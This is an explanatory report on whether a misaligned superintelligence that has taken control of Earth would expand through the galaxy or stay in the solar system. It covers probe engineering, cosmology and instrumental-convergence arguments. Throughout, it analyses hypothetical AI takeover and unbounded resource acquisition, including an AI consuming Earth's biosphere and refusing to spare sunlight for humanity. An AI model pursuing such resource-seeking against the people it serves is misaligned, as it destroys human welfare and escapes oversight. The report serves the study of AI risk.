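# Whether a Misaligned AI from Earth Would Expand Through the Cosmos or Stay Local

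## The question and the background it needs

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including engineering. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. People discussing the danger usually ask whether a misaligned superintelligence could take control of Earth. A further question is whether, after doing so, it would claim other stars and eventually other galaxies, or remain in the solar system.

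Whether a misaligned AI would expand beyond the solar system affects how much is at stake, because the solar system holds a tiny fraction of the matter and energy that a spacefaring machine could in principle reach. Astronomers can also look for evidence that bears on the question. If civilizations elsewhere have built machines of this kind, and such machines generally spread, some trace of them might be visible from Earth, but nobody has found one so far.

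This report assumes that a misaligned superintelligence controls Earth, that nobody there can stop it, and that it can build almost anything that physics and the available material allow. Many people doubt that such a system will ever exist or that it could gain such control, but the question of expansion arises only if one grants both. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the If Anyone Builds It online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superintelligence, starts from much the same place. It supposes a new superintelligence on Earth with a great many strange goals, none of them best served by humans who are alive and free. Yudkowsky and Soares confidently expect it to want the stars as resources, but the answer depends a good deal on which strange goals it has.

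In this report, an AI expands if it sets up self-sustaining machinery beyond the solar system that goes on to build more elsewhere. Sending a single telescope to the nearest star would not count. An AI stays local if it never expands in this sense, however much of the solar system it uses. For example, an AI that took Mercury apart and surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would still be local.

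The word "never" matters because an AI could delay expansion for a long time and lose little. Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the region a civilization could still affect shrinks in volume by only about one part in five billion each year, so a delay of a million years would put roughly 0.02% of its galaxies out of reach. An AI that stayed around the Sun for that long might only be preparing to expand, so the delay would be weak evidence that it meant to stay.

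### Four scales of power

Four sizes of domain come up repeatedly: Earth, the solar system, the galaxy and the reachable universe. They are natural stopping points because, as Ord observes, making fuller use of one level seems much easier than moving up to the next. They are usually compared by power (energy per second), with starlight as the yardstick. The figures below are Ord's.

| Scale | Source of the power | Watts | Kardashev label |
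|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Sunlight that strikes the planet | 2×10¹⁷ | Type I |
| Solar system | The Sun's whole output | 4×10²⁶ | Type II |
| Galaxy | All the stars of the Milky Way | 4×10³⁷ | Type III |
| Reachable universe | All the stars in every galaxy within reach | 4×10⁴⁶ | none originally; Ord adds a fourth level |

The labels go back to the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 classified civilizations by the power available to them. Writers have since used them loosely. Kardashev defined Type I as humanity's power consumption at the time, which *Starry Messages* (2010) gives as 4×10¹² watts, about fifty thousand times less than the sunlight figure now in common use. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Griffith and colleagues, 2014) drops the fixed numbers. It defines a Type II civilization as one that uses a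 significant fraction of its star's light, and a Type III civilization as a galaxy-spanning collection of Type IIs.

The scale also has a continuous version, K = (log₁₀ W − 6)/10, where W is power in watts. Human energy use, which Wright and colleagues put at about 1.7×10¹³ watts, rates roughly 0.7. Because the scale is logarithmic, this is further from Type I than it sounds. Reaching a value of 1 would take about six hundred times as much power, and matching all the sunlight that strikes Earth, the figure in the table, would take roughly twelve thousand times as much.

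An AI that wanted a lot of energy would have reason not to stop at Earth, because energy used on a planet ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) calculates that even a species able to convert all the sunlight falling on its planet, with perfect efficiency, could not go much beyond Type I on the Kardashev scale. An AI might tolerate temperatures that living things could not, but moving its industry off the planet would be easier. So the interesting version of staying local is an AI that uses the whole solar system.

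That is already a two-billionfold increase over Earth. Sunlight is also a fair measure of the energy the solar system offers, because the planets together have only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Wright and colleagues estimate that converting all of that mass into energy with perfect efficiency would yield no more than the Sun gives out over its lifetime. An AI could exceed the Sun's output for a short time by using up the planets faster.

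Space is expanding, and on the standard cosmological model the expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies are permanently leaving the reachable universe. Ord puts its present radius at 16.5 billion light years for something moving at the speed of light, measured by where the galaxies are now. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, but their combined power is only about a billion times the Milky Way's because most are smaller and dimmer. For spacecraft that average a tenth of the speed of light, the radius is a tenth as large and the region contains a thousandth as much matter.

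At each of these scales, more energy is available than starlight provides. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass, and Ord notes that a civilization able to use such a process could do far better than one that only collected starlight. But the proportions between the scales matter most to the AI's choice. By the figures in the table, an AI that stays local would have only one part in 10²⁰ of the power that might be available. If it could travel only slowly, less would be within reach, and the local share would be perhaps one part in 10¹⁷. Whether the AI would regard giving up the rest as a loss depends on its goals.

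### Goals, utility and expected utility

A final goal, also called a terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. *If Anyone Builds It* compares the difference to driving, where people have many different destinations but nearly all must stop for fuel. The thesis that very different final goals call for some of the same means, including resources, is called instrumental convergence. In this literature, a machine "wants" something if its choices reliably steer towards it, whether or not it has feelings.

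Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the standard of a particular agent's final goals. Agents rarely know what their actions will lead to, so they compare actions by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the standard model, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. A real superintelligence may fit this idealised model only loosely, but the model makes the choice between staying and leaving easy to describe.

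Suppose an AI controls the solar system and can launch a fleet of probes. The launch would use up 1% of its resources. The fleet has a 10% chance of securing 100 more stars and a 90% chance of being lost.

Take first an AI whose final goal is to have as many computers running as possible, and let its utility be the number of stars that power them. Staying gives it 1. Launching gives it

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 100.99 ≈ 11.

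It launches, and would even at much worse odds, because with these payoffs any chance of success above one in ten thousand is enough.

Now suppose an AI's final goal is to finish one enormous calculation, and the solar system has more than enough resources for it. The AI's utility is 1 if it finishes and 0 if it does not, so controlling a hundred extra stars would not add to the utility of finishing. Suppose also that it has a 99.9% chance of finishing if it stays, and that diverting material to the probes would lower this to 99.8%. The AI stays because its expected utility is 0.999 if it does and 0.998 if it sends the probes.

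The two AIs are equally intelligent and face the same physics and the same odds. They differ only in their goals, which are to get more of something for the first and to complete one task for the second. But a finite task does not guarantee that an AI stays at home. If a backup site at another star would raise the chance of finishing from 99.9% to 99.95%, the second AI would launch too.

A real system might also have both bounded and open-ended goals. *If Anyone Builds It* supposes an AI with anywhere from a hundred to ten million goals, and argues that a larger share of the universe is useful for any that are open-ended. Such an AI could satisfy nearly all of its goals within the solar system and still have a reason to leave, provided that more resources keep helping with at least one goal and that leaving does not endanger the others.

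### The Fermi question

In 1950, over lunch at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. His question has come to stand for a puzzle about time: a single expanding civilization could have settled the Milky Way by now, yet there is no accepted sign of one, here or anywhere else. The galaxy is about 13 billion years old. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) points out that a craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in a million years, and so could have crossed it 4,500 times since Earth formed. Settling the galaxy would take longer, but perhaps not much longer. Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, cites minimum estimates of one to ten million years, and Vidal and colleagues give a range of 50 million to a billion years for exploring the galactic disk at well below light speed. Even a billion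 years would have left plenty of time, especially as most stars in the parts of the galaxy thought suitable for life are older than the Sun.

Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 concluded that humanity is alone. Vidal and colleagues call the argument flawed because people have barely begun to search for probes or traces of past visits. This objection is good for a small, inert probe in the asteroid belt, but weaker for a civilization that used most of the galaxy's starlight, which people could notice without searching the solar system.

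Gros disputes a different premise, that a civilization which starts expanding will never stop. In his model, expanding civilizations can stagnate and stagnant ones can start expanding again. Each colony counts as a separate civilization, which need not inherit its founders' ambitions. If expanding civilizations stagnate often enough, their number levels off instead of growing exponentially, and the galaxy could contain quite a few civilizations without being full. As evidence that stagnation is frequent, Gros points out that human societies have changed character within a few thousand years. This evidence may not apply to machines. An AI that could copy its goals exactly into every probe would lack the ordinary human reasons for losing interest, so the premise Gros rejects may be closer to the truth for AI.

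The absence of visible alien civilizations may have nothing to do with what machines choose. Robin Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to develop into a visible, expanding civilization. The filter could lie at the origin of life, long before anyone builds a computer.

### What visible expansion requires

For a superintelligence to expand and for distant astronomers to notice, all of the following have to hold.

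- The AI's goals reward expansion. Something it wants for its own sake has to go better, in expectation, with other stars than without them.
- The delay is acceptable. Crossing the galaxy at a tenth of light speed takes a million years, and even at light speed it would take, on Ord's figures, 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies. An AI that cared only about the next century would gain almost nothing from either.
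- The journey is feasible. A craft has to survive the trip, slow down at the end of it and build an industry from whatever it finds. Between groups of galaxies it may have to coast for millions of years.
- The AI can trust its distant copies, or does not need to. Ord raises the possibility that the values of far-off settlements drift until the original aims fail. Copies that drifted might ignore the AI that sent them, or turn on it.
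- Rivals do not deter it. Another expanding power could make spreading dangerous or not worth the fight, though fear of being second might equally well make an AI hurry.
- The result gives off detectable heat. Energy taken in must eventually go out again, and Wright and colleagues expect most of it to leave as infrared radiation. An AI that claimed a galaxy but used little of its power would be hard to spot. There is even a motive for doing this, since computation needs less energy in a colder universe, and a very patient AI might hold its resources in reserve for hundreds of billions of years.

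Visible expansion requires all six conditions to hold, so it is less likely than it seems when each condition is considered separately. If each had a 90% chance of holding, given that those before it held, all six would hold only 53% of the time. At 80% each, they would all hold 26% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, and a single factor can shift several of them at once. For instance, an extremely patient AI would tolerate long delays and also have more time to solve the engineering problems.

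Unlike the other conditions, heat affects only whether anyone could tell that the AI had left, not whether it leaves. A machine that spread widely but ran cold might look much the same from Earth as one that never left its home star.

An AI from Earth would stay local if its own goals or circumstances broke the chain at any one point. But if many such machines exist in the universe, the chain has to break for practically all of them to explain an empty sky, because a single machine that kept expanding and used energy wastefully could fill a galaxy with visible heat.

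## What spreading between stars and galaxies would cost

An AI with the whole solar system at its disposal would not have to send much to another star. The usual proposal is a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds on arrival. One cycle would go like this:

1. Launch. A machine that stays at home, such as a magnetic gun or a laser, pushes the probe up to speed, so the probe carries no fuel for the outward push.
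2. Cruise. The probe coasts with its engine off, for decades or centuries on the way to a nearby star and for millions of years on the way to another galaxy.
3. Braking. No machine waits at the far end to catch the probe, so it must carry its own means of stopping.
4. Mining. It lands on an asteroid or a small planet, sets up solar panels and extracts metals and other materials from the rock.
5. Copying. It makes tools, then a factory, then new probes, following plans in its memory.
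6. Relaunch. It builds a launcher of its own and sends the new probes onwards.

The solar system pays only for the first generation. Later probes come out of material at the destination.

### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated the resources needed for the most ambitious version of this, sending probes to every galaxy within reach. They wrote about humanity, but their assumptions arguably suit an AI better. They assume that machines can do any task that anyone can do, and that the whole civilization wants the project.

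The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a large set of collectors around the Sun, built with material from Mercury. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels power machines that dig up rock, launch it into space and turn half of it into mirrors, which beam energy back to Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting rock, and that each batch takes five years to process. On these figures, the first square kilometre of panels lifts enough rock in five years for about 670 square kilometres of mirrors. Because each batch of mirrors powers more digging, the work accelerates. They calculate that it would use up Mercury in 31 years, with most of the planet removed in the last four.

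Recalculating from the same inputs gives closer to 35 years, but the difference hardly matters. Heat is a bigger problem. Lifting all of Mercury's material against the planet's own gravity takes 1.8×10³⁰ joules. If that is only a tenth of the energy used, about 1.6×10³¹ joules goes to other parts of the work. If most of that turned into heat at Mercury within four years, the surface would reach well over 10,000 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the core, but they do not account for this much heat. The AI would have to process the rock elsewhere or work more slowly. Keeping the surface at 1,000 kelvin would make the job take roughly 100,000 years.

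But a thousandth of the swarm could power all the launches below in about eight months. Digging up the thousandth of Mercury needed to build it would take about 200 years at that temperature.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's main design, the part of the probe that copies itself (the replicator) weighs 30 grams. They arrive at this figure partly by analogy with an acorn, which can weigh a gram and grows into a large tree that makes more acorns. Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, from a fusion-powered probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very cautious assumptions.

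Braking makes the probe far heavier than the replicator. A rocket must carry fuel to slow down its remaining fuel, so the mass grows exponentially with the speed it has to shed:

launch mass ÷ final mass = exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c)]

Here v is the speed of the probe, c is the speed of light, and u is the effective speed of the exhaust, about 4% of light speed for Armstrong and Sandberg's nuclear fission rocket. Stopping from 10% of light speed takes a launch mass about 13 times the final mass. Stopping from 50% takes a launch mass about a million times the final mass, so a 30-gram replicator needs a 31-tonne probe. Armstrong and Sandberg round this up to 35 tonnes and compare the probe with three other designs.

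| Means of braking | Launch speed | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Sun's whole output for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

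The last design relies on the expansion of space to slow the probe down, which works well only for very distant targets. The times in the final column assume that a third of the sunlight becomes power and half of that power becomes motion, so a sixth of the Sun's output goes into moving the probes. Six hours of sunlight is about 0.07% of the Sun's output in a year.

Take one fission probe as an example. Its kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 1.155. That gives

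0.155 × 35,000 kg × 9×10¹⁶ m²/s² ≈ 4.9×10²⁰ joules.

Humanity uses this much energy in about eleven months. The Sun emits 3.8×10²⁶ joules every second, enough for 780,000 such probes, or 130,000 after the losses.

With 500-tonne replicators, the energy required rises by a factor of about 17 million, to between 754 and 11,400 years of the Sun's total output. That is no longer trivial, but an AI could send far fewer probes and let them replicate after they arrive.

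Most of the paper's other figures are correct. The kinetic energy for the one-kilogram probe is ten times too high, though the total for that design is right, and the greatest distance is given once in megaparsecs instead of gigaparsecs. The galaxy counts are about 10% higher than the stated distances and density of galaxies imply. The fission design would use about a third of Mercury's uranium-235, at the abundance Armstrong and Sandberg assume, so there is enough, but the margin is smaller than it is for energy.

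They say little about the launcher. To reach half the speed of light, a magnetic gun that accelerated a probe at a thousand times Earth's gravity would need a barrel about as long as the distance from the Sun to Saturn. They also suggest lasers and particle beams, which wouldn't need a barrel but would have to stay aimed at a small target over a similar distance.

### Crossing the galaxy

An AI that wanted the Milky Way first could use slower probes and shorter journeys. If it moves from star to star, the crossing time is

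T = D/v + (D/h) × t

where D is the distance across, v is the speed, h is the length of each hop, and t is the time a probe needs to copy itself and launch the next one. Take a galaxy 100,000 light years across, a tenth of light speed, hops of 10 light years and a copying time of 500 years, which is the figure for Freitas's design. The flying takes a million years and the 10,000 stops take five million, so the total is six million. With hops of 100 light years it falls to 1.5 million.

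The copying time therefore matters more than the speed in the first case. For human settlers, Gros cites estimates of 1,000 to 100,000 years to establish each new colony. With 10-light-year hops, the same formula then gives 11 million to a billion years to settle the galaxy, which probably explains much of the disagreement about how long it would take. A machine that needed no breathable air or growing population should be near the low end.

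A patient AI could also avoid most of the braking problem by travelling slowly. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed. Its kinetic energy is 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much as sunlight delivers to one square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. A fission rocket of the kind described above would need less than a third of the payload's mass in fuel to stop it. Crossing the galaxy would take ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

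### Why the reachable universe has an edge

The expansion of space limits how far a probe can travel between galaxies, however good its engineering. Gravity holds the Milky Way and the other 54 members of its Local Group together, but the distances to galaxies beyond the group grow while the probe flies. Under the standard cosmological model, these distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Measured in today's distances, a light signal will then travel half as far in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. The distances it covers add up like the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2, so the signal never gets beyond a fixed distance.

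A coasting probe's range falls short of a light signal's by more than its lower launch speed alone would explain, because the expansion of the universe also slows the probe relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg's probe, launched at half the speed of light, reaches about 4 billion light years. A craft that maintained that speed would reach a little over 8 billion, giving it access to about eight times the volume.

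Hopping between galaxies lengthens a probe's route only slightly, which weakens Armstrong and Sandberg's argument that the detour is a reason to send each probe straight to its target. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, took the positions of 44,215 galaxies from a large simulation and found the shortest routes with no hop longer than 60 million light years. On average, they were only 1.1% longer than a straight line. Stopping to copy takes a few centuries or millennia, which is negligible next to a flight of millions of years. Each stop also restores the probe's speed, so hopping is better unless copying goes wrong, though more generations do give errors more chances to change the probes' goals.

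Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts are lower than the 20 billion that Ord gives for the whole reachable region, partly because their probes slow down. They also took their number of galaxies from *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić and colleagues, 2005), which counts only bright ones.

Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach, but the loss becomes serious only over very long waits. By Ord's figures, waiting a billion years would lose 20% of the reachable galaxies, waiting 10 billion years would lose 80%, and after about 150 billion years only the Local Group would be left. He notes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the speed of the craft, or the chance of success, by one part in five billion. So an AI that gave distant gains full weight would have good reason to spend a long time testing its probes rather than launch the first design that might work.

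All this assumes a constant density of dark energy, the name for whatever is speeding up the universe's expansion. Recent results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the positions of galaxies, have put that in some doubt. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (Bamonti, 2026) puts the preference for a changing dark energy at 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which other data are combined with DESI's. The ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, called w, is exactly −1 if the density is constant. Ord explains that values between −1 and −1/3 would still leave a finite reachable region. A value that stayed above −1/3 would remove the limit, and one that stayed below −1 would eventually tear even atoms apart.

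The fit that departs most from the standard model puts w at about −0.75 today and rising. If its formula continued to hold, w would pass −1/3 by the time distances had grown by half, and the edge might then disappear. But Bamonti stresses that the formula is a convenient curve for describing past expansion, and that quite different physics could have produced the same expansion. That makes it a poor guide to the next hundred billion years. The 16.5-billion-light-year radius is less certain than it seemed a few years ago, but nobody has a better figure.

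Armstrong and Sandberg also run the calculation in reverse, counting the galaxies from which probes could have reached the Milky Way by now. They find about 2.6 million if the probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed.

### What could stop a probe

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points of their design. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram strikes with the energy of a grenade, which is the most they assume a probe could survive. They calculate from a model of the dust between galaxies that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the farthest targets, and they allow 40. But the number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust, and ten times as much dust would raise it to several hundred trillion. They conclude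 that even getting beyond the Local Group would then be difficult. However, the exponent in their formula is also proportional to distance, so even with that much dust, a galaxy a tenth as far away would need only about 31 probes.

A worse difficulty is the assumption that every probe can fold itself down to a cross-section of one square centimetre. This is conceivable for a probe of a few kilograms, but 35 tonnes of solid uranium at that width would form a needle about 18 kilometres long. A more compact craft, with a cross-section of one square metre, would meet 10,000 times as many dust grains. Even at half the speed of light, it could expect several hundred hits with the energy of a grenade on its longest journey, so it would need protection. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a light shield that flies ahead and ionizes incoming grains so that a magnetic field on the probe can deflect them,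 but they leave this out of their calculations. Space is dustier inside galaxies than between them, and they concede that the fast probes might have to start from staging posts well outside the Milky Way.

The fuel needed for braking is just as sensitive to small changes in assumptions. The fission design assumes that the engine extracts 90% of the energy theoretically available from its fuel. At 50%, the launch mass would rise from 31 tonnes to about 3,400. The rocket also has to consume itself until only the 30-gram replicator is left, but a uranium reactor stops working long before it is that small. An AI could get around both problems by accepting a heavier payload, a lower speed or greater energy use. At 50% efficiency, the launches would take about two days of sunlight instead of half an hour. The AI might also brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, which pushes against the target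 galaxy's magnetic field.

The probe also has to work on arrival, and no engineer can test a machine over millions of years. Ord suggests resistance to damage, self-repair and redundancy. Redundancy would take little energy. If only one fission probe in a hundred survived, sending 460 to each galaxy would give a 99% chance that at least one arrived, for less than five days of sunlight in total. This assumes that probes fail independently. Extra probes would not help if they all shared a fault that appeared after a million years. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that contents able to stay inert between stars could probably stay inert between galaxies. Their argument is weak, because the journey between galaxies can be tens of thousands of times longer. A cautious AI could start with nearby stars to find out how its machines age.

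The remaining objection is that nobody has built a machine that makes all of its own parts from raw material. Living things show that self-replication is possible, and an acorn does it with very little mass, but they start with air, water and soil and do not make computer chips or launchers. Ivliev replies that complete replication is unnecessary, since probes could carry spares, repair themselves and build only some of their parts locally. He imagines each successful probe producing two or three more. This would be enough to scatter probes among nearby stars, but a lineage that depended on parts from home would stop when the parts ran out. To keep spreading, the machines must eventually make everything, including chips. A superintelligence might manage this, and the 500-tonne case leaves room for much factory equipment.

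### What people are building now

Fully self-replicating spacecraft still exist only as designs, and NASA's study of a self-replicating lunar factory, from the early 1980s, remains a standard reference. But plans for industry in space have recently grown in scale, and most of them are meant to supply computing power for AI.

According to Ivliev, in March 2026 SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced a chip factory in Austin with a target of one terawatt of computing capacity a year, about 80% of it for orbit. In June SpaceX showed a first design for an orbital data centre, a satellite with about 120 kilowatts of computing power. It planned to seek permission for up to a million of these satellites. Google, Amazon and Blue Origin have disclosed similar projects.

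The SpaceX roadmap ends with factories on the Moon that make solar panels and radiators from local material, and an electromagnetic launcher that sends satellites into deep space. That would cover much of the mining, manufacturing and launching in the cycle above, but not copying the factory itself. These are company targets, and Ivliev treats them as ambitions whose engineering nobody has validated. The satellites planned for the near term would be made in factories on Earth.

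## Why many different goals would call for more resources

An AI that could launch probes using few resources would still need a reason to launch them. The reason most often offered comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Omohundro (2008). Computing and acting on the world both use space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and he concludes that "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." The *Instrumental convergence* article on Arbital, a site of explanatory essays on AI alignment, uses this conclusion as its central example.

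In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the small-scale example of a chess-playing robot that breaks into other machines and steals resources because they would help it play. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that such systems would rather have resources sooner, since they can then use them for longer and keep others from getting them. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless designers counteract them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word misleading, since people with all sorts of aims file tax returns because it saves them trouble, not because they have a drive to do it.

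Bostrom, a philosopher, extended the argument to space. He argues that even an AI with no rivals would have reason to keep acquiring resources after it had enough computers to run its own mind, although it would lack the status motive behind much human accumulation. Mature technology could turn raw matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backups and defences, and these could easily use more than one planet's resources. A single successful self-replicating probe would be enough to open up the space beyond that planet. He therefore expects a sphere of infrastructure to grow outwards from the home planet at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of space puts the rest of the universe out of reach.

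In premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. The AI chooses the plan that it expects to serve its final goals best.
2. Every plan takes space, time, matter and free energy, and mature technology can turn these into nearly anything the AI needs.
3. However much the AI already has, extra matter and energy would still help with at least one of its goals, and getting them would cost less than they yield.
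4. No rival stops it, and none of its goals gives it enough reason to leave the extra resources alone.
5. So it goes on acquiring resources until nothing more is within reach.

Premise 3 extends the argument from Earth to the cosmos, since the first two premises would be just as true of an AI that stopped at the Moon. Bostrom supports it mainly by arguing that probes would take so few resources that expansion would be worthwhile even if the extra resources gained were of only marginal value. He overstates the gain a little when he speaks of a large portion of the observable universe, because the region that Ord counts as reachable is less than a twentieth of it, though that is still enormous. Bostrom made the same case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, he estimated that the matter and energy open to a spacefaring civilization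 could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, or 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives.

### A model with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into mathematics. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent picks an action for each region. Some actions are available only if the agent commits certain resources to them, and actions can use resources up or produce new ones. Whatever the agent gains in one region joins a common pool that it can spend in any other. Its utility is a sum over regions,

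U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the state of region i when everything ends. The agent picks the feasible plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever state the region is in.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it brings in new resources and every step returns at least what the agent put into it. They prove three things about a region the agent is indifferent or nearly indifferent to.

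- If a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. This is a weak result, since another plan that leaves the region alone may be just as good.
- If the resources from the region also make possible a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every best plan takes some.
- This remains true if the agent does care about the region, provided that the improvement elsewhere is larger than the most the agent could lose there.

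Their toy example, the Bit Universe, illustrates this. Each region is a row of cells that hold 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. Changing a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about.

Suppose the home region has ten cells, all 0, and each cell changed to 1 is worth a point. A neighbouring region has six cells, all 0, and the agent is indifferent to them. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves the neighbouring region alone, it has to burn five home cells to change the other five, for a score of 5. If it burns the neighbouring region's six cells, it can change six cells at home, then burn two of the remaining four to change the last two, for a score of 8. This is the highest possible score, and every plan that reaches it burns the whole neighbouring region.

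The agent might give some weight to leaving its neighbour untouched. If it values that at 2 points, restraint scores 7, which is still too low for the agent to choose it. At 4 points, restraint scores 9, so the agent chooses it and the neighbour survives.

In the next case, the agent is again indifferent to the neighbour. It is also indifferent to a newly added distant region, which takes 4 units of energy to reach.

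| Case | Energy brought home | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Six-cell neighbour, no journey | 6 | 8 |
| Six-cell neighbour, journey to a region of 20 cells | 6 − 4 + 20 = 22 | 10 |
| Six-cell neighbour, journey to a region of 3 cells | 6 − 4 + 3 = 5 | 7 |
| Ten-cell neighbour, no journey | 10 | 10 |

The journey to the larger region yields more than it uses up, while the journey to the smaller one yields less. In the last case the agent already has all the energy it can use, so even the 20-cell region would add nothing. The second and third outcomes correspond to the two ways premise 3 can fail. But if 1s in the 20-cell region were also worth points, the agent in the last case would go there and score 18. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give both motives for space travel. An agent can reshape new regions to its liking or use what it finds there for something else.

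The theorems don't cover the journey, because it permanently uses up 4 units and a cheap lunch must never leave the agent with a net loss of resources. Even the paper's example of a cheap lunch, solar panels that take energy to build and return it later, fits the definition only if a time step is long enough for the panels to produce as much energy as they took to build. For a distant region, the gains and losses have to be calculated, as in the table.

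The model also makes expansion look easier than it is, since energy from a distant region is available at home as soon as the agent burns a cell. The agent loses nothing by waiting, because only the final state counts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also note that the agent is more or less omniscient. They think a real system that only approximated this agent would probably take the same resources if it could work out how, but the model can't be used to predict when it would start.

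### Three goals

How much an AI gains from other stars depends a good deal on whether anything has to come back from them.

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, the standard example, would not need distant resources sent back to it, because a paperclip counts wherever it is. The solar system contains about 2×10³³ grams of matter. Arbital assumes that the stars within reach would yield 10⁵⁵ paperclips. At a gram each, their mass would be closer to that of all the ordinary matter within reach, including gas, than to that of the stars alone. But even if the figure were a hundred times smaller, the solar system's share would be negligible. Premise 3 is therefore about as secure as it could be for this goal.

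The case is less clear for an AI whose goal is to compute an answer. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, give the example of a machine that wants to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and takes the resources people depend on to do it. *On Eating the Sun* argues that sufficiently difficult computations would require the Sun as raw material. Whether they would also require other stars depends on how long they take. Suppose the AI sends machines to a similar star 10 light years away, at a tenth of the speed of light, and they start work on arrival. They arrive after 100 years, and their results take another 10 years to come back, so they don't help if the AI could finish at home within 110 years. If the work would take 10,000 years at home and can easily be divided between the two stars, the second star cuts the time to about 5,055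 years.

Even then, finishing sooner matters only if the AI prefers an early answer or might otherwise never finish. A calculation with no end, such as Bostrom's example of computing the decimals of pi, is more like making paperclips, because there is always more to do.

The third goal is to preserve one object forever. In Arbital's example, an AI wants a button to stay pressed, so it builds a fortress around the button and uses up another star to raise the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. The figures are placeholders, and it is not obvious what the star would be for, though it could plausibly fuel repairs. Fusing Jupiter's hydrogen into helium could supply a gigawatt for about 3×10²⁵ years, which would be far more than enough if the AI wanted the button pressed for a trillion years. But an AI that wanted it pressed forever would still benefit from more fuel, because each additional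 store would let the repairs continue for longer.

The AI would have to bring that fuel to the button or move the button to the fuel. Accelerating hydrogen to 1% of the speed of light takes less than 1% of the energy that fusing it releases. At 10% of light speed it takes about 70%, before any losses or braking, so moving the fuel that fast is hardly worthwhile. An AI willing to move fuel slowly could therefore gain net energy by bringing it in from nearby stars.

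Bostrom argues more generally that an AI that cared only about its home planet would still want the rest of the cosmos, both to compute better uses for the planet and to defend it. Distance also weakens this argument. Measured in today's distances, a signal can go only half as far if it has to return, so even the result of a calculation could never get home from seven-eighths of the reachable volume. An AI that cared about one place might have good reason to gather nearby stars, but it would have much less reason to settle the farthest galaxies unless it feared that someone might come from there.

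### Earth as well as the stars

The physicist Frank Tipler suggested that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because there are so many resources elsewhere in space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that he would have to show that taking Earth's resources would use more resources than it yields. Each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, 10⁸ joules in living matter.

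These amounts are tiny for an AI that could use the whole Sun, but they would still be gains. All the living matter on land would supply as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 40 microseconds. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, calculates that leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm for Earth would mean giving up 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but doesn't hand over.

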